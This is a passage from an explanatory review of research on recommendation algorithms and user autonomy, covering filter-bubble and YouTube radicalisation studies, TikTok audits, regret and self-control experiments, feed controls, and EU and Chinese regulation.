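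Piccardi's participants had no comparable choice to review. They had agreed to take part in an experiment, but 74 per cent said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. An order of posts they hadn't selected had slightly shifted their feelings towards millions of other people. This is closer to the hidden influence that worries philosophers, even when the result is less hostility. Leaving the feed alone wouldn't have removed the problem, because X's own ranking also determines how many hostile posts people see, and its users have no comparison group to show them its effect.

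## Audits and usage records of live platforms

Few researchers can change what people see on a live platform, so most observe the platform as it is. They use automated test accounts, histories that users donate, or logs. People in the European Union have a legal right to request their histories from companies. Logs come either from the platform or from a research firm that records the browsing of a panel of volunteers.

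All of these methods face the difficulty that the system and the user respond to each other. A rise in viewing can therefore reflect a new taste or just a larger supply, and records of skipped videos help to tell the two apart. Suppose a man watches 2 of the 5 chess videos in his feed one month and 10 of 30 a few months later. The share he watches has fallen from 40 to 33 per cent, which slightly favours the supply explanation, but a log without the skipped videos would show only the rise from 2 to 10.

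Test accounts avoid part of this difficulty because they have no tastes that could change, but this also means they can't show whether a feed changes what people want.

### The filter bubble

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser argued that personalised search results and feeds were enclosing people in information that matched their interests and views, often without their knowledge. He asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" during the country's 2011 revolution. One friend's first page of results prominently featured the revolution, while another's didn't mention it.

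Other people's informal tests came out differently. The journalist Jacob Weisberg asked five people with different politics to run the same searches and found only minor differences. Differences between people's search results don't prove that anyone's view of the world has narrowed, because that depends on what people would otherwise have read.

In 2015, Facebook researchers compared the political content that users saw and clicked on with what their friends had shared. Ranking reduced content from the other side by 5 per cent for conservatives and 8 per cent for liberals. Users' clicking habits reduced it by a further 17 per cent for conservatives and 6 per cent for liberals. Critics objected that ranking and choice can't be separated, because the ranking learns from earlier clicks.

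Seth Flaxman, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao examined the browsing of 50,000 regular news readers in 2013. They found that social media and search increased the separation between left and right, but people got most of their news by going directly to outlets they already knew. Algorithms were therefore unlikely to be the main reason for one-sided reading. These findings are less informative about YouTube and TikTok, where software chooses much more of what people watch.

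### Who watches extreme videos on YouTube

YouTube has said that recommendations account for 70 per cent of viewing time. Critics feared that these recommendations led people step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones, a path many called a rabbit hole. In 2019 the company changed its system to recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. It later reported that the viewing of such videos and of harmful misinformation that came from recommendations had fallen by half. Outsiders can't recreate the earlier system to check what it did.

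In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) studied 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020. A browser extension recorded the videos participants watched and the recommendations they saw. The researchers identified "alternative" and extremist channels from lists compiled by academics, journalists and campaign groups. Alternative channels present discredited views on controversial topics as unfairly marginalised, and extremist channels include those of white supremacists.

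Only 15 per cent of participants watched any video from an alternative channel, and 6 per cent watched one from an extremist channel. Just 1.7 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6 per cent for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist ones. Heavy viewers tended to have expressed hostility towards women in a survey two years earlier. About half of the views came directly after a visit to another website, such as a social network or a search engine.

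Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes using a definition with four conditions. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video was from a more extreme type of channel than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
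| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Such events were rare, although 3 per cent of YouTube's American audience would still be several million people. The definition may miss some of the system's influence. In the experiment on X, people followed activists they had found through the ranked feed. If YouTube recommended an extremist channel to someone in 2018 and he subscribed, his viewing in 2020 would count in this study as something he had sought out. Chen and colleagues accept that susceptible viewers may have become radicalised before 2019, and they describe their count as a lower bound.

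### Comparing a viewer with an account that only follows recommendations

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) designed an audit to compare what an automated account watches when it follows YouTube's recommendations with what a person with the same history would choose without them. If the account ends up watching partisan videos, that alone doesn't prove the recommendations made its viewing more partisan, because the person might have chosen even more partisan videos.

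The researchers started with the browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022 and selected 125 viewing histories, 32 from centrist viewers and 93 from people who watched far-right news. Histories of the far-right kind made up only about 1 per cent of the total. For each selected history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three chose only from recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, another took a random video from the sidebar, and the third took a random video from the home page.

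On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person did. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right news in the original history. The researchers also switched accounts with far-right histories to a centrist's viewing. Far-right videos disappeared from their sidebar recommendations after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the home page after 90.

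Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the gap between the real person and the other accounts to the person's preferences. But those preferences may partly result from years of earlier recommendations, and the comparison can't remove that influence. The real person may also have found many of the partisan videos in YouTube's recommendation lists. If a home page offers 14 moderate videos and one extreme one, an account that picks at random will choose the extreme one on average once in 15 visits, while a committed partisan may choose it every time. The system could therefore be more moderate than its most extreme users and still supply much of what they watch. The audit also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and covered only desktop computers.

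Logs from before the 2019 changes are also somewhat reassuring. In an earlier study of browsing from 2016 to 2019, Hosseinmardi and others found that people's viewing of radical videos didn't increase on average over time or during long sessions. YouTube therefore very probably wasn't steadily drawing its typical viewer towards extremism. But an average can't rule out that it did so to a small number of people, and the logs didn't record which recommendations those people saw.

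### How closely TikTok follows its users

TikTok's main feed depends less on subscriptions than YouTube does, and it adapts to how long people watch each video. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of the feed reflects users' past behaviour. The study used histories donated by 347 people and analysed the first 1,000 recommendations for 220 of them. It counted a video as personalised if it resembled something the user had already responded to. For example, a video counted if the user had liked or finished one of the 50 videos before it and the two shared a hashtag.

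Just over half of the videos passed this test, but some would have passed by chance, because many videos carry the same popular hashtags. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, 20 per cent still passed. Allowing for this, they estimate that between 30 and 50 per cent of the recommendations reflected users' interests.

The estimate may be too high, because unrelated videos can share a hashtag. It may also be too low, because the software might show a knitter a gardening video if other knitters enjoy gardening, and a test based on hashtags would miss that connection. If the estimate is roughly right, the user's past behaviour didn't obviously explain at least half of the feed, which doesn't fit the idea that users are shown only more of what they already watch.

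In a more recent audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), test accounts with a single interest got a similar share of matching videos. The accounts searched for a topic, watched 25 videos about it, and then scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed. They watched everything on their topic and skipped the rest. Comparison accounts skipped every video.

| Topic | Share of feed for interested accounts | Share of feed for comparison accounts |
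|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% |

Sports betting videos became about 30 times as common in the test account's feed within a single run of 200 videos. Unlike a typical user, the account watched only betting videos, so the increase shows how far the feed can adapt rather than what most people see. It still matters for autonomy, because someone with a gambling problem may behave somewhat like the test account.

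The feed doesn't amplify every interest in this way. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 automated accounts in September 2025 and January 2026, most of them for about an hour a day over 15 days. They used a language model to identify which videos matched each account's interests. One group of 32 accounts began by watching 25 videos on one side of a divisive topic. These accounts then watched, liked and bookmarked videos in the main feed that took the same side, along with any cooking videos.

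The eight accounts interested in American politics together saw 5,117 videos about it. Those interested in the idea that the Earth is flat saw 735 on their topic, those interested in vaccines saw 126, and those interested in climate change saw only 6. Cooking videos eventually took over the feeds for these last three topics. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity explains the whole difference, since the leading hashtags for vaccines and for American politics had been used a similar number of times. For some topics, then, the feed moved accounts away from an interest they had shown, which is the opposite of what Pariser feared. A company might have good reasons for this where misinformation is common, but a user who wanted climate news would also have lost some control over what she saw.

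Accounts that started on one side of American politics mostly saw videos from that side. Four other accounts watched both sides equally and saw more videos opposed to the right than in favour of it. Some audits around the 2024 election had instead found a push to the right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that current events may have affected their result.

### How long an audit's findings last

Audits of the same platform can also disagree because the platform has changed or because the test accounts didn't work as intended. In early 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated TikTok audits that other researchers had carried out a few years before (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). The earlier audits had found that following a creator affected the feed most, but in the repeat, viewing time had the strongest effect. Overlap between the feeds of accounts that behaved identically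 had also fallen from about 35 per cent to 10 per cent, so even large differences between two users' feeds may have nothing to do with the users.

Mosnar and colleagues then requested their accounts' data from TikTok. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows were also missing from the data of ordinary accounts used only through the website, while those made in the mobile app appeared as expected. Pecher's team also used the website, so their accounts' likes may have counted for less than they intended. TikTok had banned 20 of the accounts in the repeat by the time the researchers checked.

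Studies of YouTube have also become harder to repeat. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), many YouTube audits relied on a data service that the company no longer offers. A finding about either platform is therefore best read as a description of its system at the time of the study.

### Tastes over many years

None of these audits lasted long enough to detect a gradual change in taste, but ratings left over many years might reveal one. *Exploring the filter bubble* (Nguyen, 2014) examines such ratings from the film site MovieLens. The researchers divided each user's history into blocks of ten ratings and used detailed descriptions of the films' content to measure how similar the films in each block were. They left out each user's first 15 ratings and those from the following three months, because people might have been rating films they had seen before joining.

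One study compared users who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks of ratings with users who had never taken any. The films each person rated became more alike over time in both groups, but less so among those who took recommendations. People may therefore narrow their own tastes as they learn what they like, and recommendations may slow this narrowing. A simulation, *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, produced the same pattern, although its recommendations also made different users more alike.

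The MovieLens users chose whether to take recommendations, so the groups may have differed from the start. People curious enough to try recommended films might have kept broader tastes even without the recommendations. The result still counts against the claim that recommenders inevitably narrow the tastes of those who rely on them most.

A study of Amazon book ratings provides contrary evidence. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023), Rystrøm asked whether it became harder for customers to move on from old tastes between 1998 and 2018. He used a measure called barrier to exit, from Rakova and Chowdhury's *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019). It estimates how much activity it takes for a user to show that she has lost interest in a category.

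For each period, the method gives a reader a score for a category such as thrillers. The score rises with the number of thrillers she rates and how highly she rates them. The method also calculates the usual range of her scores. Suppose this range is 10 to 30 and her scores over five periods are 32, 25, 20, 15 and 8. She has gone from above her range to below it, and her barrier to exit is the sum of the scores in between, 60. If her scores had been 32, 20 and 8, it would have been 20.

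Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by about 1.8 per cent a year, or 43 per cent over the two decades, after he adjusted for how many books people rated. But he had no record of what Amazon recommended to anyone, and he says that he has no "smoking gun". A reader who finishes a favourite series while starting on history books would have a high barrier even if nothing had made it hard for her to switch. The measure also applies only to people who rate many books and then leave a category, about 50,000 of some 15 million reviewers. Any readers whom recommendations had kept on thrillers for good would not appear in the results.

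Neither set of ratings includes people whose tastes developed without a recommender. If a service gradually moved all its users' tastes in the same direction, comparing users would not reveal it. Comparing decades would not isolate the service's effect, because fashions, prices and the books on sale also change. Researchers would need to keep similar people on different systems for years and measure their tastes outside those systems. The two-year trial at Wayfair lasted long enough to be useful, but it recorded what people bought, not whether their tastes changed.

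## Surveys and paid-choice studies of regret and self-control

Researchers have studied whether people are glad about what they watch and buy by asking them about particular posts, videos and purchases, and by offering them money or tools to use their phones less. People's choices about money or about locking their own phones are harder to fake than survey answers, but they usually concern a whole app rather than its recommendations.

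### Posts people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, surveyed 806 American Twitter users. In February 2023 they collected the first ten posts from the feed Twitter ranked for each person and the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. They showed participants both sets mixed in random order and asked them what emotions each post expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

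The ranked posts expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left people feeling worse about those opponents, but people still wanted the ranked posts slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. The ranking did worse than chronological order only on politics, by 0.18, so it probably did somewhat better on other subjects. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, and that result alone would have suggested that the ranking suited them better on politics too.

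The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 posts as 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it dropped posts from the other side and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell sharply and people saw no more from their own side than before. The simulation is only a rough guide to what people would select from the whole of Twitter, because there were so few posts to choose from and the engagement ranking had picked half of them.

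In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) found less sign that people would shut out opposing views. They asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build an ideal news feed from 15 real Facebook posts for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their original engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking even less than random selections did, so participants were moving popular posts down or leaving them out. They favoured trustworthy sources but mixed left and right about as much as the engagement ranking did.

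The researchers had balanced the 15 posts between left and right, which made a mixed feed easy to produce. They used invented readers so that participants would have less reason to make themselves look good. But people can also choose high-minded posts for a stranger, so these feeds show what participants think a feed should contain, which may not be what they would read themselves.

The study also can't show how often people's behaviour conflicts with their wishes, because the researchers left out the four people who showed no conflict. Their test for conflict was easy to meet. Participants spent a minute reacting to a mock feed, then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted more of. The researchers counted participants as conflicted if they had engaged with a low-quality post but gave that type one coin or none. An equal division would have given each post 1.25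 coins, so giving one coin is weak evidence that a participant didn't want that type of post.

What people say they want also depends on how carefully someone asks. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), a language model interviewed people about the feed they wanted, suggesting refinements and raising borderline cases. Of the participants, 48 per cent preferred the resulting feed to a baseline and 29 per cent preferred the baseline. The preference for the new feed was strongest among those whose first descriptions had left out their more particular tastes. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) acknowledges a different weakness in asking about values instead of posts: people may not want a feed that matches their values. Someone who values achievement, for example, may not want to read about other people's promotions before bed.

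### Control, blame and regret

In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 per cent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38 per cent preferred chronological feeds and 44 per cent algorithmic ones. Heavy users may know better what ranking offers them, people who like ranked feeds may spend more time on them, or the preference may come from habit. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 American adults, 35 per cent said social media had a positive effect on their own lives and 30 per cent said it had a negative one. For smartphones, the figures were 65 and 13 per cent.

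People seem more satisfied with their feeds when they feel in control of them. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the young adults who were happiest with their feeds tended to believe that they shaped the content themselves. One said, "I and I alone curate my own feed and content." Another had liked a single post about a conspiracy theory and then received a flood of similar ones.

Shoppers also distinguish between taking advice from AI and letting it decide for them. *Poll finds shoppers want approval before AI reorders household goods* (2026) reports a Harris Poll survey in which 70 per cent of American respondents were comfortable with AI recommending household products, as were 86 per cent in India, 80 per cent in Brazil and 58 per cent in the United Kingdom. But many respondents wanted to approve purchases and substitutions themselves.

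A SmartCustomer survey found that some shoppers regret having followed AI advice (Walk-Morris 2026, *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations*). In another survey, most adults said they had at some point blamed an algorithm for a decision they regretted (Sandle 2026, *More than half of adults have blamed an algorithm*). That result is weak evidence that algorithms caused the bad decisions, because it includes people who blamed an algorithm only once, and blaming software is a convenient way to excuse one's own choice.

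Counts of regrets can also mislead if they ignore how much people watch from each source. Between July 2020 and May 2021, the non-profit Mozilla gathered 3,400 reports from nearly 1,700 volunteers about YouTube videos they wished they hadn't watched. Fortune (2021) reported that 71 per cent of the regretted videos had come from YouTube's recommendations. Tubefilter (2021) reported the journalist Casey Newton's objection that recommendations account for most viewing and so would account for most regrets anyway. YouTube puts their share of viewing time at 70 per cent, almost the same as their share of regrets. Mozilla's comparison of rates is more informative. Volunteers were 40 per cent more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had sought out. This difference may partly arise because people who search for a video already have some idea of what they will get.

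In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) measured regret closer to the moment. For a week, 21 Android users, mostly undergraduates, answered questions after a total of 1,445 social media sessions. How far a session exceeded what the person had intended predicted regret about twice as strongly as its length did, and length mattered much less once the researchers took this gap into account. People also regretted sessions more at night and after using productivity apps, when they probably had something more important to do. However, they reported the gap afterwards, and someone who already felt regret might wrongly remember having meant to stop sooner. Ahmed and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people seldom regretted sending messages or posting but often regretted scrolling through feeds and following recommendations.

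Even accurate reports of regret don't prove a loss of autonomy. A woman who reads three reviews, picks a film and finds it dull regrets a choice that was her own. An investor can also lose autonomy without regretting it, if a chatbot steers him into the more expensive of two funds and he never learns that the other was cheaper. Regret is stronger evidence of lost autonomy when a person has broken a plan she had already made, because she is then judging her choice by a standard she set before she knew the outcome.

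### Testing self-control with money and time limits

People who say they use their phones too much may only be saying what they think they should. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment in which people could act on such statements. In 2020 the economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements. An Android app measured the time participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. About 40 per cent wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, and 42 per cent didn't want to change it.

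The researchers wanted to separate two causes of heavy use. One is habit, in which using an app today makes a person more likely to use it later. The other is a self-control problem, in which a person uses the app more than she planned to.

To measure habit, researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. These participants reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. They no longer had a financial reason to hold back, so the earlier reduction had probably weakened the habit.

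People also form habits they are glad of, like practising the piano, so the study tested self-control with a feature that let participants set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. Someone who always stops when she intends to would gain nothing from it. Yet 89 per cent of those who had the feature used it without being paid to, and the group's average app use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

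Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that, without self-control problems, participants would have used the apps for 48 fewer minutes a day, a 31 per cent reduction. Habit accounts for part of this, because each unplanned hour makes another more likely. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

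In the model, this overuse costs each person only $4.62 over three weeks. At 48 minutes a day, or nearly 17 hours in total, that is less than 30 cents per hour of overuse. If that is right, most of the extra time was only slightly worse, by people's own standards, than what they would have done instead. The figure depends on simplifying assumptions, and the researchers stress that people can overuse a product and still get a great deal from it.

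The limits are better evidence of second-order desires than questionnaire answers, because people who set them accepted a real restriction. The person who sets a limit may be too strict, as the reflective self may be in the two-selves model. But the reduction lasted the full 12 weeks, which suggests that most people didn't come to see their limits as a mistake.

Participants also used their phones more than they had predicted. In their original paper, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song conclude that people are only partly aware of their self-control problems. Surveys may therefore understate self-control problems among people who don't notice them, though they may also overstate them among people who want to sound disciplined.

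The 31 per cent covers everything people did on these apps, including reading messages from friends and looking things up in a browser. The experiment didn't change anyone's feed, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of recommendations. Short videos have become much more common since 2020, so the figure may be different now. The researchers guided participants through setting their limits, and they expect that only offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

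### Paying for everyone to leave

A person with perfect self-control might still use a platform she dislikes because everyone she knows is on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this with TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on giving up each platform for four weeks, according to their later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

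The researchers told students that the choices involved real money. They said they would later draw an amount at random and offer it for deactivating the account, but only to students whose answers showed that they would accept it. A student who overstated her price could therefore miss out on a payment she would have accepted. The table shows the average answers of each platform's users.

| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
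|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| The student, while others at the university are asked to do the same | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| The student and all other participants at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Economists normally use figures like the one in the first row to estimate what a product is worth to people, and by that measure both platforms look valuable. The last row reverses this result for the same people. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users preferred that everyone leave. So did most students who didn't use the platforms, including 83 per cent of those not on TikTok. This suggests that other people's use of a platform can make someone worse off even if she never joins.

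Among users who wanted everyone off a platform, 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent of those on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. Few students wanted to be rid of apps in general. Only 5 per cent would have preferred a world without Maps, which the researchers included because it has no social side.

The exact shares are less certain than the overall pattern. When the researchers asked directly, without money, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform. The TikTok figure is far below the 60 per cent who would pay for a shared break, perhaps partly because that break meant a month without TikTok on one campus, not a world without it. Students may also be more influenced by what their peers are doing than older people are.

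These results undermine the idea that people consent to a platform by using it. If a student opens Instagram every day, the company can infer that she would rather be on it than be the only one of her friends who isn't, but not that she is glad it exists. People can be trapped this way without being wronged, since customs like giving expensive presents may work the same way. Ranking isn't necessarily to blame either, because a student who stayed off Instagram could miss her friends' news just as easily if the feed were chronological. Still, the trap limits what she can achieve alone. A time limit can help her if she scrolls more than she means to, but it helps much less if she would be happy to scroll less only when her friends did too.

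## User controls and legal rules, and how well they work

Most large platforms now let people adjust their recommendations, and laws in the European Union and China require some of these controls. The controls could help people whose habits conflict with what they want on reflection, but only if people find them, use them and get what they asked for.

### What people can change

On 13 October 2026 Meta gave Facebook users a chatbot prompt where they can add or remove interests by describing in their own words what they want to see (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Instagram already had a similar feature. TikTok offers topic settings and keyword filters, although the company says the topic settings don't remove any subject entirely. Most services also have a "not interested" button, and some have a reset, which clears what the software has inferred about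 a person. After a reset on Instagram, the software starts learning again from what the user does next.

Researchers have proposed finer controls. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 19 people try an imitation of TikTok with sliders for how much the feed should rely on information such as their searches, their friends' activity, their age and their location. Another setting let them favour recent behaviour over old habits, and a diary listed how their actions had changed their recommendations. Participants said the features helped them understand the feed and made them trust it more. The study shows that such controls appeal to people, but it doesn't show whether people would keep using them, because participants were clicking through a simulation designed to provoke discussion. Brown's philosophical case for recommenders that users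 can question and correct depends on controls of this kind.

### When behaviour contradicts an instruction

How well a user control works depends on the rule for handling what the user does next. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, imagines someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks because a friend is being tested for it. The friend turns out to be well, but the feed keeps showing material about the illness. Suppose the reader tells the software to stop, then a week later clicks on a headline about a new treatment. Someone has to decide in advance whether that click cancels the instruction.

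In a simple hypothetical design, the software adds one point to a user's score for a topic each time she finishes a video about it and subtracts six when she taps "not interested". It recommends the topic whenever the score is above zero. If she has finished five videos about an illness, one tap lowers her score from 5 to −1 and the recommendations stop. If she then finishes two more that friends sent her, the score rises to 1 and the recommendations resume, even though she never withdrew her instruction. A platform could instead treat "not interested" as a filter that blocks the topic regardless of what she watches.

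Meta says that it combines users' instructions with its existing signals, which sounds closer to the points system. That design can help when a user's preferences change. A man who asked for fewer cooking videos while on a diet may have forgotten the request a year later, and his clicks would be the only sign that he had changed his mind. But if he made the request because he couldn't resist the videos, his clicks are what he was trying to overrule, and the points system would count them the same way in both cases.

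Trattner proposes letting people choose between asking to see less of something and pausing or removing it. A request to "show less" could fade as behaviour changes, while a pause or removal should last for its stated time unless the user ends it sooner. He also wants platforms to explain what they will show instead. The filter would still make mistakes. For example, someone tired of disaster videos might stop seeing her local newspaper because it sometimes reports on disasters, even though she wants to keep it.

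### Tests of the buttons

The best-known test of user controls is a 2022 study of YouTube by the non-profit Mozilla, with 22,722 volunteers. They installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos, and Mozilla randomly assigned them to groups. In each of four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback. In a comparison group, it sent nothing. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

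| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Even the most effective control left more than half of the unwanted recommendations in place, and the button whose name best described what people wanted was the least effective.

Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick reported a very different result in a 2024 paper. They had each automated account watch many videos on one topic and then repeatedly use a single method to get rid of that topic. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88 per cent of the topic's videos from the home page. No method had much effect on the recommendations shown beside a video.

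Part of the gap comes from what the researchers measured, since a video can resemble a rejected one without sharing its topic. But the accounts also pressed the button repeatedly and did little to contradict it, while Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube as they liked. The button may therefore work well until a person's other behaviour outweighs it. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports something similar on TikTok, where European Commission investigators concluded that "not interested" stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos but kept their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the result.

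Many people never use the controls available to them. Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed 300 American adults alongside their test and found that 44 per cent didn't know YouTube's "not interested" button existed. Of those who knew, 83 per cent had used it, or about 46 per cent of everyone surveyed. A control's visibility seems to affect how many people use it. X puts the choice between its ranked and chronological feeds at the top of the home screen, and about a quarter of participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were already using the chronological one. These participants were active users who had agreed to join a study, so the share among all users may be lower.

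Platforms tend to report how many people use a tool, which is easier to measure than whether it helps. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, finds that TikTok does this in its risk assessment. She points to a similar problem with TikTok's automatic safeguard, which spaces out videos that break no rule but might do harm in long runs. TikTok cites its removals of rule-breaking videos as evidence that the risk is under control, but those figures can't show whether someone still gets several sad videos in a row.

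### Filters on the user's side

People can also rearrange a feed after the platform has delivered it, without relying on the company to follow their instructions. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile posts up or down in this way. The researchers chose the direction in that experiment, but the same method can reorder a feed to suit the user's own preferences.

The system in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* lets people set a weight for each of 19 values, such as caring and achievement. A language model estimates how strongly each post expresses each value, and the software ranks posts by the weighted sum, much as a platform's value model does. Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5. A post about a promotion that expresses achievement at 0.8 and caring at 0.1 scores −0.3, while a post about helping a neighbour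 that expresses only caring, at 0.7, scores 0.7 and ranks higher. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants built feeds that reflected their chosen values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement.

A language-model agent can take a written request instead of weights. In 2025 Wujiang Xu and colleagues proposed an agent that reads the user's instruction and reorders the recommender's list before she sees it. On four sets of past records, it ranked items about 17 per cent more accurately than earlier methods. But accuracy here meant putting the item a person had actually chosen near the top. The test therefore relied on revealed preference again, and the results are little evidence of whether the agent would keep to an instruction that contradicted the person's habits.

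A filter of this kind can only choose from what the platform sends, so it can't add climate news to a feed that has none. Extensions also work mainly on computers, whereas most scrolling happens in phone apps that don't allow them. The user also has to trust whoever runs the agent, who could have sponsors of their own.

### What European and Chinese law require

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. Under Article 27, online platforms must explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems, including which criteria matter most and why, and how users can change those parameters. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them at any time from the part of the screen where the content appears. Article 38 also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly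 users in the EU to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that isn't based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.

The second option doesn't have to be chronological. A list of the most popular posts could also comply, but in field experiments on shops and podcasts, such lists drew people towards the same few items. These articles also don't give people a general right to a reset. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects, but the guidelines are voluntary.

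China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, give users more rights on paper. Article 17 requires providers to offer either recommendations that aren't based on personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off, and to stop at once when a user switches it off. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags that describe them. Article 8 forbids models that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. Shoppers might not keep personalisation off for long, though, since Alibaba's customers bought far less from the home page without it.

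A right to choose a feed does little for users if the app doesn't keep their choice. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over this, in what *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026) calls the first court case to apply the Act's rules on recommender systems. The group complained that the unprofiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram were hard to find, and that the apps switched back to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them and sometimes when she moved to another part of the app. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled largely for Bits of Freedom. It ordered Meta to make the choice easy to reach and to keep it in place, with a penalty for each day of delay. Meta said it would appeal.

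The duty to explain can also produce very little information. Fabbri notes that the page where Facebook was supposed to describe the main parameters of its notification recommender was blank until March 2025.

### Recommendation power

The EU's Digital Markets Act deals with the largest platforms' power over other businesses, but some of its rules also apply to recommendations. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) defines recommendation power as the combination of information power and intermediation power in a single ranking. A platform has information power when it decides which options people notice, and intermediation power when sellers depend on it to reach customers. The paper compares rankings with what an independent adviser would suggest and lists 15 objectives that could lead a platform to depart from that advice, including sponsorship, promoting its own products, engagement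 and keeping users dependent on its services.

Their companion paper, *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, gives a simple formula for the score of a product:

Score = value to the user − α × price

The platform chooses α, the weight its ranking gives to price. Suppose one pair of headphones is worth €100 to a shopper and costs €80, and another is worth €90 and costs €60. If α is 0, price doesn't count, and the first pair ranks higher, with a score of 100 against 90. If α is 1, the score is what she gains from the purchase, and the second pair ranks higher, with 30 against 20. Franck and Peitz show that when all the products cost the same to make, setting α to 0 amounts to giving sellers' profits the same weight as customers' gains. A shop could therefore know a customer's tastes perfectly, have no product of its own in the list, and still steer her to the worse deal.

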